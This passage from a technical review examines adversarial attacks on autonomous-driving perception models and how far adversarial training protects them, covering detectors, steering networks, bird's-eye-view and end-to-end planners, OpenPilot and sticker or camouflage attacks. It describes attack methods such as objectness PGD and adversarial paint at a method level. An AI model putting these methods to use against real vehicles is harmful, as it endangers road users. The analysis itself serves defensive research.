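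On Waymo, the model with the same change had the best scores, but it was probably giving nearly the same angle for every image. Its accuracy was 67.70% and its average error was 18.00 on clean, combined and unseen images alike. A network that responded to the road would be unlikely to do equally well on clean frames and badly degraded ones. If this model did ignore the image, it still beat every other method in the table on this dataset, which makes the Waymo rows weak evidence about steering.

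### Training time on the Honda images

Villarreal and colleagues timed a training epoch on the Honda data with ResNet-50. AutoJoin took 131 seconds, compared with 164 for AugMix, which trains on blends of randomly edited images, and 785 for the method of Shen and colleagues. A later version of their paper reports 109, 118 and 759 seconds, and 90 seconds for ordinary training. By these newer figures, AutoJoin takes about a fifth longer than ordinary training and 8% less time than AugMix, down from 20% less in the earlier version.

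Shen and colleagues' method takes much longer per epoch than AutoJoin, mostly because each of its epochs covers the clean set and nine altered copies, ten times as many images as AutoJoin's. Its time per image is lower. The total time needed to reach a given accuracy matters more to developers. Shen and colleagues report that on SullyChen their method passed its rivals' final accuracy after 2,500 seconds, a tenth of the time those rivals had trained for, but AutoJoin was not among them. Their method does need a lot of preparation, though, including generating and storing 2.1 million altered images before training starts. The AutoJoin timings don't include PGD training, so they don't measure how much time AutoJoin saves over it.

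### What the FGSM and PGD tests measured

AutoJoin also did well against gradient attacks transferred from another network. On A2D2, with a PGD budget of 0.1 (about 26/255), its accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 76.9% for Shen and colleagues' method and 51.1% for ordinary training. Villarreal and colleagues computed the attacked images on a separate network trained only on clean data, then showed the same images to every model, so these results do not measure white-box robustness.

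The gap between the two can be very large, as it was for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. A white-box test of AutoJoin would be easy to run because its decoder is removed before the car drives, so the attacker needs only the gradient of the steering network.

Even as a transfer test, the result is less impressive than the ranking suggests, because AutoJoin came first by starting from a higher clean accuracy. At the largest PGD budget, it lost 3.6 points from that accuracy, while MaxUp, which trains on the most harmful of several randomly altered copies of each image, lost only 2.2. The attack may also have been weak, since PGD did slightly less damage to the ordinarily trained network than one-step FGSM did (51.1% accuracy under PGD, 50.1% under FGSM).

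### The missing attack on both networks

The studies can be sorted by which network, if any, the attacker used to work out the change to the image.

| Network used to compute the attack | Work | Could the attacker target the autoencoder and driving network together? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Papachristodoulou and colleagues; Song and colleagues; Shen and colleagues (no autoencoder) | No |
| The protected model alone | Traffic-sign autoencoders of 2025 | No |
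| A separate model with ordinary training | Villarreal and colleagues | No |
| Unclear | *Preprocessing-based Adversarial Defense for Object Detection via Feature Filtration* | Unclear |

An early experiment shows why the last column matters. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes an autoencoder trained to turn attacked images back into the originals. It worked very well, even on attacks computed against classifiers that weren't used to create its training images. But attacking the autoencoder and classifier as a single network took significantly smaller image changes than attacking the classifier alone, so the filter made the system weaker against an attacker who knew about it. The 2025 traffic-sign filter was trained on the same kind of image pairs and could have the same flaw.

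AdvAE and AAA address this flaw by running PGD through both the filter and the protected model at every training step. No published driving study appears to do the same, whether for signs, detection, segmentation or steering. *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (2022) mentions a related filter, a sparse autoencoder trained on clean and PGD images. It warns that the filter is not a universal defence, because PGD examples cannot represent every type of attack, and that the filter, like adversarial training, still needs a supply of adversarial examples.

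## What does adversarial training gain in the driving models themselves?

When developers retrain the driving network itself, a white-box test only has to run PGD on that one network. Object detectors become much more robust in such tests, but they lose far more clean accuracy from the training than classifiers do. Several studies of driving models don't report clean accuracy after training, or they test with attacks prepared against the weights from before retraining, which makes their gains harder to trust.

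### Several losses in one detector

A classifier gives one answer per image, so an attacker has one loss to raise. A detector such as YOLOv4 adds up three losses, for objectness (the probability that a candidate box contains anything), box position and label:

L = L_objectness + L_position + L_label

The gradients of the label loss and the position loss with respect to the image can have opposite signs at the same pixel. Suppose slightly brightening a pixel raises the label loss by 3 and lowers the position loss by 2. An attack on the sum of the losses brightens the pixel, which makes the label worse and the box better. An attack on the position loss alone darkens it.

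Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, measured this disagreement in SSD, a detector that has only two losses because it treats background as one more label. The gradients of the two losses differed in size and often in direction. But an attack on either loss also damaged the other task, because both tasks share most of the network.

Their training method gives each loss its own attack:

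1. Move each image to a random point within a budget of 8/255.
2. From there, take one FGSM step that raises the label loss and, separately, one that raises the position loss.
3. Keep whichever altered image has the higher total loss.
4. Update the weights on that image.

They trained SSD in several ways on PASCAL VOC and attacked each version at 8/255. DAG is a published attack on labels, and RAP is a published attack on both labels and positions. The figures are mAP in percent.

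| Attack used in training | Clean | Label attack | Position attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Label loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Position loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Sum of both | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Worse of the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

Ordinary training leaves the detector almost useless under attack. The last method restores 28 to 38 points of mAP, but it lowers mAP on clean images by 24.1 points, a third of the original score. Mądry and colleagues' wide classifier lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy at the same budget. On COCO, the same method raised SSD's mAP under RAP from 2.8 to 16.5 and lowered its clean mAP from 39.8 to 27.8.

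Training on the sum of the losses, the most direct copy of the method used for classifiers, did worst on clean images and worse than Zhang and Wang's method under every attack. Attack strength doesn't explain the gap, because Zhang and Wang's method attacks one part of the loss at a time, and for small changes an FGSM step on the summed loss raises the total at least as much as a step on either part. They attribute the gap to interference between the two tasks' gradients. Where the gradients disagree, the larger one decides which way the pixel moves, so training may rarely include a full-strength attack on the other task.

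*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) reports a similar drop in accuracy on clean images, nearly 30% for an SSD that started at 77.5% mAP. It attributes part of the problem to a second conflict, between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones, and proposes convolutions that adapt to whether the image is clean or attacked.

The averages also don't show differences between objects. Zhang and Wang list small objects among their robust detector's typical failures. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021), which tries to even out robustness across classes, found that the classes that withstood attacks mostly appear as large objects. A distant pedestrian or stop sign appears small, and the car needs to detect it in time to brake, so an average over everyday photographs may overstate the benefit for driving.

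### Training against objectness attacks

In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Choi and Tian (2022) added the third loss. They used YOLOv4 on KITTI, which contains street scenes of cars, cyclists and pedestrians filmed from a car, and on a subset of COCO with eight kinds of traffic object, including stop signs and traffic lights.

The detector was most vulnerable to attacks on objectness. Ten-step PGD at 8/255 lowered mAP on KITTI from 80.1% to 24.3% when it attacked objectness, but only to 69.4% when it attacked position and 70.5% when it attacked labels. On the COCO traffic images, the objectness attack lowered mAP from 66.1% to 19.0%, and neither of the other attacks lowered it by more than four points. The example images show many false objects under the objectness attack. A detector considers many boxes, most of them empty, and raising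 the objectness of a few empty ones is enough to make it detect a car that isn't there.

Choi and Tian's training method computes a one-step attack of size 4/255 for each of the three losses, keeps the attacked image with the highest total loss, and updates the network on that image and the clean original together. They compared it with training on other attacks. The table gives mAP in percent under ten-step PGD on objectness at 4/255.

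| Attack used in training | KITTI | COCO traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Position | 37.9 | 33.2 |
| Labels | 39.3 | 31.7 |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| Sum of all three | 39.7 | 34.6 |
| Objectness | 49.4 | 33.3 |
| Worst of the three | 42.3 | 34.8 |

The best results are 21.0 points above ordinary training on KITTI and 12.6 points above it on the COCO images. Little of the gain on COCO comes from objectness, since training on the summed loss gains 12.4 points and even training on label attacks gains 9.5.

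On KITTI, training on objectness alone beats the worst-of-three method by seven points, even though that method can also choose objectness attacks. Choi and Tian suggest that label and position gradients conflict more on KITTI, so training against one undoes some robustness to the other. Their evidence is a plot of altered copies of one KITTI image. Copies that attack the label loss and copies that attack the position loss form separate groups, and copies that attack objectness overlap both. Reducing whole images to two dimensions can exaggerate such gaps. A simpler explanation is that the winning model trained on the same loss that the test attacked. The only other test attacked the sum of the losses, which objectness dominates so much that the two attacks do almost equal damage.

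Choi and Tian give no clean mAP for any of the trained detectors. Including clean images in every update probably keeps the loss in clean mAP below Zhang and Wang's 24 points, but a carmaker couldn't decide whether a 21-point gain under attack is worthwhile without knowing how much accuracy the detector loses when there is no attack. Even the best KITTI model scores 30.7 points lower under attack than the undefended detector does on clean images.

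### Steering networks

A steering network predicts an angle rather than a class, so a test has to define how large an error counts as a successful attack. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, scaled steering angles from −1 to 1 and counted an attack as successful if it moved the prediction by more than 0.3. They retrained three networks on road images from Udacity, an online school that ran a self-driving contest, together with adversarial examples from one of five attacks.

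The table shows the effect of adding examples from an iterated form of FGSM to the training data. Clean error is the root mean square error on unaltered images. A network that always predicted "straight ahead" would score 0.207. The other columns show attack success rates. The optimisation attack searches for a small change to the image that shifts the steering angle, and AdvGAN trains a second network to produce such changes.

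| Network | Clean error | Iterated FGSM | Optimisation attack | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 0.096 → 0.089 | 59.2% → 39.3% | 91.2% → 95.2% | 99.5% → 99.9% |
| Nvidia DAVE-2 | 0.106 → 0.112 | 31.8% → 12.0% | 99.3% → 98.8% | 99.5% → 99.7% |
| VGG16 | 0.091 → 0.089 | 16.2% → 5.8% | 95.8% → 99.1% | 98.0% → 99.0% |

Retraining helped only against the weakest attack. AdvGAN still succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on all three networks, even after the networks trained on its examples.

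This is a poor result for the defence, but it isn't a fair test of Mądry-style training. Deng and colleagues added adversarial examples to the dataset and retrained, whereas Mądry and colleagues recompute the attack at every step. Some of the attacks were also very large. AdvGAN could change each value by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is about 77/255 and almost ten times the usual limit. The optimisation attack penalises larger changes but sets no fixed limit. Retraining had only a small effect on clean error, which fell for two of the networks, and this is consistent with the training having barely constrained them.

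Even without a defence, attacks designed on one of these networks were much less dangerous when used on another. Deng and colleagues found an average success rate of about 4%, though one attack designed on VGG16 succeeded on 30.0% of images against the Nvidia network. They conclude that makers should keep model details secret, but this stops helping once someone copies the weights from a car.

### Segmentation and 3D detection from above

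Many newer systems merge images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. One network can then place three-dimensional boxes on this map, and another can segment it by marking the areas that vehicles occupy. Attacks on ordinary street-scene segmentation also exist. The survey by Li and colleagues lists three on Cityscapes, one of them black-box.

*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a paint pattern that hides a car from such networks. The researchers optimised the pattern on one detector, BEVFormer-base, by making its map of a scene with the painted car look like its map of the same scene without the car. They then created 500 simulated scenes containing the painted car and fine-tuned eight networks on them. Detection scores are average precision,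 and segmentation scores are the overlap between predicted and true vehicle areas.

| Network | Task | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | Detection | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 |
| BEVFormer-small | Detection | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 |
| BEVFormer-tiny | Detection | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 |
| BEVFormer-base-seg-det | Detection | 0.750 | 0.329 | 0.683 |
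| BEVFormer-small-seg-det | Detection | 0.634 | 0.331 | 0.599 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | Segmentation | 0.509 | 0.253 | 0.614 |
| Cross View Transformer | Segmentation | 0.609 | 0.307 | 0.567 |
| SinBEVT | Segmentation | 0.570 | 0.273 | 0.549 |

With adversarial training, BEVFormer-base recovers almost everything it lost, while the small and tiny versions recover 44% and 26% of their losses. These three results are consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust training needs model capacity, but small-seg-det also recovers most of its loss.

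The test used the same camouflage pattern and car model as the training, with different camera settings, so a network could pass by learning that this particular paint means "car". Lyu and colleagues did not design a new camouflage against the retrained networks, as an attacker would. They also give no scores for normally painted cars after training, so it is unknown whether the networks got worse at detecting them. Lift-Splat-Shoot scored higher on camouflaged cars after training than it had on ordinary ones before, which suggests that the gain was not only robustness. All eight networks had learned from real photographs and then made a single pass over 500 simulated scenes, so the 500 more in adversarial training may have helped by giving them more training on simulated images. Fine-tuning on another 500 scenes with normal paint would separate this effect from robustness to the camouflage.

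*SABER* (2025) fine-tunes BEVDet, another bird's-eye-view detector, for two epochs after replacing 10% of its training data with PGD images at 8/255. It then tests the detector against a different kind of attack, a three-dimensional adversarial object placed in the scenes. Detection scores still fell substantially, even though the object was designed against the original BEVDet rather than the fine-tuned one.

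### End-to-end driving networks

An end-to-end network links perception, prediction and planning, so an error in one part can spread to the rest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, note that earlier adversarial training for driving dealt with separate tasks, such as 3D detection from one camera or from lidar. Their method, MA²T, adversarially trains the whole network. They tested it on two networks, UniAD and VAD, using nuScenes, a dataset of city driving with six cameras.

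UniAD has five modules, which track objects, map the road, predict motion, predict which space will be occupied, and plan the car's path. MA²T adds noise to the camera images and to the signals passed from tracking to motion, mapping to motion, motion to occupancy, and motion to planning. It computes all of this noise jointly, using five PGD steps to raise the sum of the module losses, because noise that targets each module's own loss can conflict. Zhang and colleagues also tried targeting the separate losses and the planning loss alone, but the sum gave the most robust planner.

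The weight update then has to balance the five losses. Every 100 batches, MA²T compares each module's latest loss with the one before and gives more weight to modules that are improving slowly:

- Rⱼ = latest loss of module j / its previous loss
- γⱼ = exp((Rⱼ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R)
- αⱼ = N · γⱼ / (sum of all γ), where N is the number of modules
- new weight = 0.2 × old weight + 0.8 × αⱼ

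If two modules start with weights of 1 and their losses fall by 10% and 30%, the ratios are 0.9 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The γ values are then 2.72 and 0.37, the α values are 1.76 and 0.24, and the new weights are 1.61 and 0.39. The module whose loss fell less now counts about four times as much as the other. Dividing by the standard deviation has this effect however small the difference between the ratios. Yet the weights that Zhang and colleagues report for UniAD stay close to 1, with planning at 1.023 and mapping at 0.981. Either they smoothed those figures or their program doesn't follow the published formula.

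The next table gives the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded paths over the following three seconds. "PGD" stands for ordinary adversarial training with L-infinity PGD on the images. In the last row, the attack comes from the other network.

| Attack | UniAD, no defence | UniAD, PGD | UniAD, MA²T | VAD, no defence | VAD, PGD | VAD, MA²T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.46 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
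| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.47 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| PGD | 2.43 | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.31 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.24 |
| Transfer | 2.12 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.76 | 1.26 | 0.72 |

For UniAD, MA²T is a clear improvement over ordinary PGD training, except under FGSM attacks, where the ordinary method does better. MA²T reduces the error under PGD attacks by 0.71 m and increases the error on clean images by 0.20 m. Ordinary PGD training reduces the error under PGD attacks by less and increases the error on clean images by 0.38 m.

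Ordinary PGD training makes VAD's planning worse on clean images and under every attack in the table. MA²T lowers the planning error under attack by at most 0.11 m but raises the clean error by 0.35 m, which makes it worse overall for any car that isn't under constant attack. The paper's text gives VAD's improvement as 0.58 m, but its table of white-box results doesn't support that figure.

After MA²T, VAD's error is 0.89 m under PGD and 1.08 m with no attack, so the PGD result can't be a worst case. PGD here raised the sum of the losses, and a change that worsens the mapping module's output may happen to improve the path. The no-attack figure may also be wrong, since the error under transferred attacks is even lower.

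An attacker who wants a crash would target the planner. Zhang and colleagues also tested this, adding noise to every module with the planning loss as the target. MA²T reduced UniAD's error by 3.49 m, or 58%, which implies a fall from about 6.0 m to 2.5 m. Both figures are far above those for PGD on the images. But this attacker also has to alter signals inside the car's computer. An attack on the planning loss through the camera images alone would be a better test of real danger.

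Zhang and colleagues also had the networks drive in the CARLA simulator, with one fixed noise pattern added to every camera image. CARLA's driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for violations. The attack lowered UniAD's score only from 39.4 to 37.9, and after MA²T training it scored 38.9 under attack. VAD's score fell from 37.7 to 25.6. Its score under attack after training is 35.4 in the paper's table but 26.9 in the text, so MA²T recovered either most of the loss or about a tenth of it. UniAD's success rate in emergency braking rose to 27.4% after training, almost double its rate before any attack. However, the table gives the same figure for traffic signs, so one of the two may be a copying error. The paper has no CARLA scores for the trained networks without an attack. The networks also drove poorly before adversarial training, when UniAD completed only 4.1% of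 merges.

### OpenPilot and YOLOv8

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested OpenPilot, driving software that people already use on the road. Its network, Supercombo, estimates the distance to the car ahead, among other tasks. The researchers attacked Supercombo by altering the part of each video frame that shows that car. They also trained a YOLOv8 model to detect only stop signs.

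They retrained each network on images altered with one attack (9,600 frames for Supercombo and 416 images for YOLOv8) and tested it on images altered with the others. They also trained a version on equal shares of all four. CAP-Attack adjusts its pattern from frame to frame as the car ahead moves, and Auto-PGD is the PGD variant used in AutoAttack. The table gives Supercombo's average error in metres when the car ahead is within 20 m. A positive error means Supercombo overestimates the distance.

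| Training images | Gaussian noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | CAP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.30 | 18.34 | 34.45 | 29.62 |
| Gaussian noise | – | 4.21 | 7.43 | 5.90 |
| FGSM | −0.06 | – | 16.83 | 12.51 |
| Auto-PGD | −0.09 | 2.92 | – | 6.50 |
| CAP-Attack | 0.18 | 3.31 | 7.78 | – |
| Mixture | 0.25 | 4.17 | 5.84 | 4.89 |

Adversarial training cut the error from 34 m, which could keep a car from braking at all, to 5.84 m. Training on random noise, which involves no attack, reduced it almost as much, and more than training on FGSM did. This is probably because Chen and colleagues made the test images by attacking the original network. Any retraining changes the weights and weakens an attack fitted closely to the old ones. New attacks on the retrained networks would show how much of the improvement is robustness, and a network retrained on clean frames would show how much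 comes from retraining alone.

Chen and colleagues warn that mixed training harms accuracy at long range, because the average error at 60 to 80 m reached −43.04 m. That would make a distant car look dangerously close and could cause needless braking. However, the error occurs only under Gaussian noise, the mildest of the four. Under the other three, the same network's average error at that range is between 0.16 and 1.47 m, so a faulty run or a misprint is at least as likely as a general weakness. Chen and colleagues don't report errors on clean frames after training.

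The stop-sign results look quite different. They are mAP in percent, and RP₂ is Eykholt and colleagues' method for designing stickers.

| Training images | Gaussian noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 70.5 | 72.7 | 95.1 | 89.0 |
| Gaussian noise | – | 89.3 | 95.6 | 84.0 |
| FGSM | 94.5 | – | 95.1 | 87.8 |
| Auto-PGD | 98.9 | 85.6 | – | 85.6 |
| RP₂ | 55.1 | 40.8 | 88.1 | – |
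| Mixture | 90.6 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 82.0 |

Most of the retrained detectors improve against noise and FGSM, but every one tested on the sticker attack (RP₂) does worse than the original detector. Training on the stickers lowers mAP under FGSM from 72.7% to 40.8%. Mixed training lowers mAP by seven points under both Auto-PGD and RP₂. Chen and colleagues report a clean mAP of about 99.4% for another defence, contrastive learning, but give no clean mAP for adversarial training.

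In the first row, Auto-PGD hurt the detector far less than one-step FGSM did, and less than random noise, even though Auto-PGD takes many optimised steps. This odd result affects everything below it. Chen and colleagues suggest that Auto-PGD has limited effect when there is only one class to detect, but that doesn't explain why random noise, which isn't optimised at all, should do more damage.

A weak attack is more plausible. Chen and colleagues give no perturbation budgets, so the noise and FGSM changes may have been larger than Auto-PGD's. Auto-PGD may also have attacked the wrong part of the loss. In Choi and Tian's KITTI tests, ten-step PGD on labels lowered the score by 9.6 points, while a single FGSM step on objectness at the same budget lowered it by 27.3. Athalye and colleagues treat a one-step attack that beats a multi-step one as a sign of gradient masking in defended models, but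 this detector had no defence that could mask gradients. The Auto-PGD implementation seems to work, since it caused the largest errors in the distance test. Whatever the cause, a retrained detector's 95% under Auto-PGD is hardly evidence of robustness, because the original detector scored the same.

### Vision-language models

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take camera images and a written instruction and answer in words, for example with a suggested manoeuvre. In *NutVLM*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider adversarial training impractical for models of this size because it needs too much computation and reduces performance on clean images. Their defence greys out suspected patches without changing the model's weights. When it detects a change spread over the whole image, it adds corrective words to the instruction. This improved the overall score on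 Dolphins, a driving benchmark, by 4.89%.

Developers can also adversarially train only the image encoder. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes adversarial fine-tuning, which typically updates this encoder, and adversarial prompt tuning, which learns a more robust text prompt and keeps the weights fixed. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP, the encoder in most current vision-language models. Part of its loss function pulls the encoder's output for an attacked image towards the original encoder's output for the clean image. Several models could then share one robust encoder, which avoids repeating adversarial training for every task. Both papers deal with general image tasks, so a developer would still have to measure the robustness gain and any drop in clean-image accuracy on driving scenes.

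## Does the protection extend to attacks that were not in the training?

Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss over a set of allowed changes to the image, and there is no reason to expect a low loss outside that set. The set is usually an L-infinity ball, which allows only a faint change to each pixel value, and a sticker lies far outside it. On a 32×32-pixel sign image, changing all 3,072 values by an L-infinity limit of 8/255 gives a total change with an L2 size of 1.7. A 7×7-pixel sticker that changes its 147 values by half the brightness range has an L2 size of 6.1, and each of its changes is 16 times the L-infinity limit.

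### Why robustness to faint noise can conflict with robustness to stickers

Training a classifier to resist faint noise across the whole image can reduce its resistance to a large change in one small area. Suppose a narrow linear classifier uses one input, with a value of 1 and a weight of 1, while a broad one uses 100 inputs, each with a value of 0.1 and a weight of 0.1. Both give the image a score of 1, and any score above zero is correct. Faint noise that lowers every value by 0.1 reduces the narrow classifier's score to 0.9 and the broad one's to 0. Lowering a single value by 1 reduces the narrow classifier's score to 0 and the broad one's to 0.9. Training against faint noise therefore favours reliance on a few strong inputs, which makes the classifier more vulnerable to a sticker placed over them.

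In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that this conflict can be total. They use Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, which has one strong feature and thousands of weak ones that faint L-infinity noise can reverse. An L1 attacker whose changes can total up to 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but cannot change the sum of the weak ones enough to matter. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier has an error rate of at least 50%, no better than giving every input the same label. They prove nearly the same result for L-infinity noise combined with small rotations and shifts of the image.

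The effect is less extreme on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against two attacks at once, using one of two strategies. The "max" strategy computes both attacks on each image and trains on the more harmful one, much as Zhang and Wang did with a detector's two losses. The "avg" strategy trains on both. The table shows accuracy when the attacker can choose the more harmful of two attacks for each image. The L-infinity budget is 4/255, the L1 budget is 2000/255, and the spatial attack rotates the image by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to three pixels.

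| Training | L-infinity or L1 | L-infinity or spatial |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, "avg" | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, "max" | 61.1% | 65.7% |

The network trained only on L-infinity noise has 71.0% accuracy against that noise, but it loses almost all its robustness when the attacker can also use a second attack. Training on both attacks restores most of it, though the "max" results are still about five points below what one network could reach if the two kinds of robustness didn't conflict. Both strategies also reached 100% accuracy on the training images, which suggests that the networks partly memorised them instead of learning features that are robust to both attacks.

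An attacker can also combine the two, for example with half the noise budget and half the rotation. This reduced the "max" network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, although it had trained on both noise and rotation. The result is relevant to driving because signs rarely face the camera straight on.

Training on more attacks can also cause gradient masking, which makes a network seem more robust than it is. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together. It seemed robust until they tried attacks that don't use gradients, which reduced its accuracy to about 50%. The network had learned brightness thresholds like those in Mądry and colleagues' network. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a pixel past the threshold, but PGD can't find that change because it follows the gradient, which is zero below the threshold.

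Filters have the same limits, as AdvAE's 0.2% accuracy under L2 attack on CIFAR-10 suggests. Some protection carries over to image changes that nobody optimised to fool the model. AAA helped with several image corruptions, and AutoJoin helped with fog and snow. But an attacker looks for the changes that training missed, so robustness to weather is a poor predictor of robustness to stickers.

### Training on patches

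If the likely attack is a sticker, developers can put stickers in the training set. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, replaced the L-infinity ball with a rectangle that the attacker can place anywhere on the image. Their training attack has two stages:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the image and find the position where it raises the loss most.
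2. Fix the rectangle there and run PGD on the pixels inside it, with a budget of half the brightness range.

The first stage runs the network once for every position. A faster version adds up the squared gradients inside each possible rectangle and tries only the ten positions with the highest totals. The rest is ordinary adversarial training.

They tested the method on a classifier for 16 kinds of US road sign, using simulated versions of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers on 40 stop signs. The attacker had white-box access and 1,000 optimisation steps. They compared the method with randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image.

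| Defence | All signs, clean | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 25.0% |
| PGD training, up to 16/255 | 97.0% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 62.5% |
| Rectangle training, fast search | 95.8% | 84.0% |
| Rectangle training, full search | 92.5% | 90.5% |

The PGD-trained classifier was robust to perturbations within the ball it was trained on, but weak against those outside it. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, it had 86.8% accuracy on the full set of signs, compared with 24.7% for the undefended classifier. Rectangle training used a single 7-by-7 square, but its protection carried over to the stickers, which are several small strips.

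The 90.5% is probably a little high, because Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik reported the best setting for each method. With other numbers of PGD steps, the full search gave between 79% and 88.5%. The test was also very small, with only 40 signs. But even 79% is well above the best alternative, so the advantage looks real. It shrinks as the attacker's patch grows larger than the training rectangle, which covered about 5% of the image. Against square patches on many kinds of sign, a classifier trained with the fast search was 90.7% accurate when the patch covered 5% of the image and 58.7% accurate when it covered 25%.

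### A detector trained on stop-sign patches

In *AdROD*, Wu and colleagues tested whether training against patches on one kind of object also protects other kinds. They trained a small YOLO detector on patched stop signs, then attacked stop signs, people, traffic lights and cars with patches added digitally to the images. The table gives attack success rates. RP₂, FTE and SysAdv are published attacks, and the last column shows results for the researchers' own defence, which generates ten new detectors from random noise for every frame and combines their outputs.

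| Target and patch | No defence | Trained on stop-sign patches | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP₂ | 70.1% | 15.3% | 18.0% |
| Stop sign, FTE | 85.1% | 18.7% | 21.8% |
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Stop sign, smooth SysAdv | 37.5% | 9.3% | 15.3% |
| Person, rectangular | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Person, square | 58.7% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| Traffic light, flush | 44.3% | 23.4% | 9.6% |
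| Traffic light, wide | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car, fixed position | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |
| Car, free position | 86.8% | 50.4% | 28.8% |

Adversarial training removes about three quarters of the attacks on stop signs and beats AdROD on all four. It removes between a third and a half of those on traffic lights and cars, but a patch in a fixed position still hides the car in 61.4% of frames. It gives no gain for people. The success rate of rectangular patches barely changes, and that of square patches rises by six points, which could be chance with 426 test images.

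It is unclear why some protection extends to cars but none to people. The patches were designed against the undefended detector, so retraining alone might have made them less effective, but that should have helped with people too. Because the patches were not designed against the retrained detector, none of these figures for adversarial training is a white-box result. An attacker who did design patches against it would probably do better, including on stop signs.

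The training only slightly reduced the detector's accuracy on unaltered images. Its mAP at 50% overlap on COCO fell from 0.562 to 0.539, a loss of 2.3 points. Zhang and Wang's detector lost 24 points when they trained it on whole-image noise. Patches on one kind of object disturb much less of what the detector has to learn than whole-image noise does.

Wu and colleagues also tested a different type of attack on the same target. They covered the whole stop sign with a semi-transparent pattern, as a projector might. Up to an opacity of 0.3, AdROD resisted this better than the detector trained on solid stop-sign patches. Above that, the pattern distorted the sign so much that every detector performed worse. A detector trained on solid patches on people did noticeably worse than the one trained on stop-sign patches, since both the attacked object and the type of pattern were new to it. Against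 a printed SysAdv patch on a real stop sign outdoors, the stop-sign detector roughly matched AdROD, while the detector trained on patches on people did much worse.

These researchers were promoting an alternative to adversarial training, and the design of the comparison favors their method. A carmaker worried about patches is unlikely to train on stop signs alone when its dataset also labels people, cars and traffic lights. The test shows that protection doesn't transfer reliably from one object to the rest, but it didn't measure how well training on all of them would work.

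### Training on a wider range of attacks

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, come closer to that test. They trained detectors on all 80 COCO classes with patches and whole-image noise together:

1. Give each object a 50% chance of getting a square patch, at a random place inside its box. If the patch always sat in the same place, the detector could learn to find the box from the patch.
2. Divide the patch into 64 small squares and keep the half with the largest gradients.
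3. Change the pixels in those squares by up to 64/255, and add noise of up to 4/255 to the whole image.

They then tested white-box attacks on each trained detector's ability to detect people. One attack puts a patch on the person. The other two, which were not part of the training, cover the person's clothes with a repeating pattern (AdvTexture) or a camouflage print (AdvCaT). The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision for people at 50% overlap.

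| Training | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Whole-image noise | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Square patches | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Selected small squares and noise (PBCAT) | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

This is the best evidence that adversarial training can protect against an unfamiliar physical attack. Precision on one set of clean images fell only slightly, from 96.2% to 95.4%. Training with faint noise over the whole image, which no one could apply to a street, helped against adversarial clothing far more than training with square patches did. This result makes it harder to generalize from the road-sign experiment, where PGD training helped only slightly against stickers.

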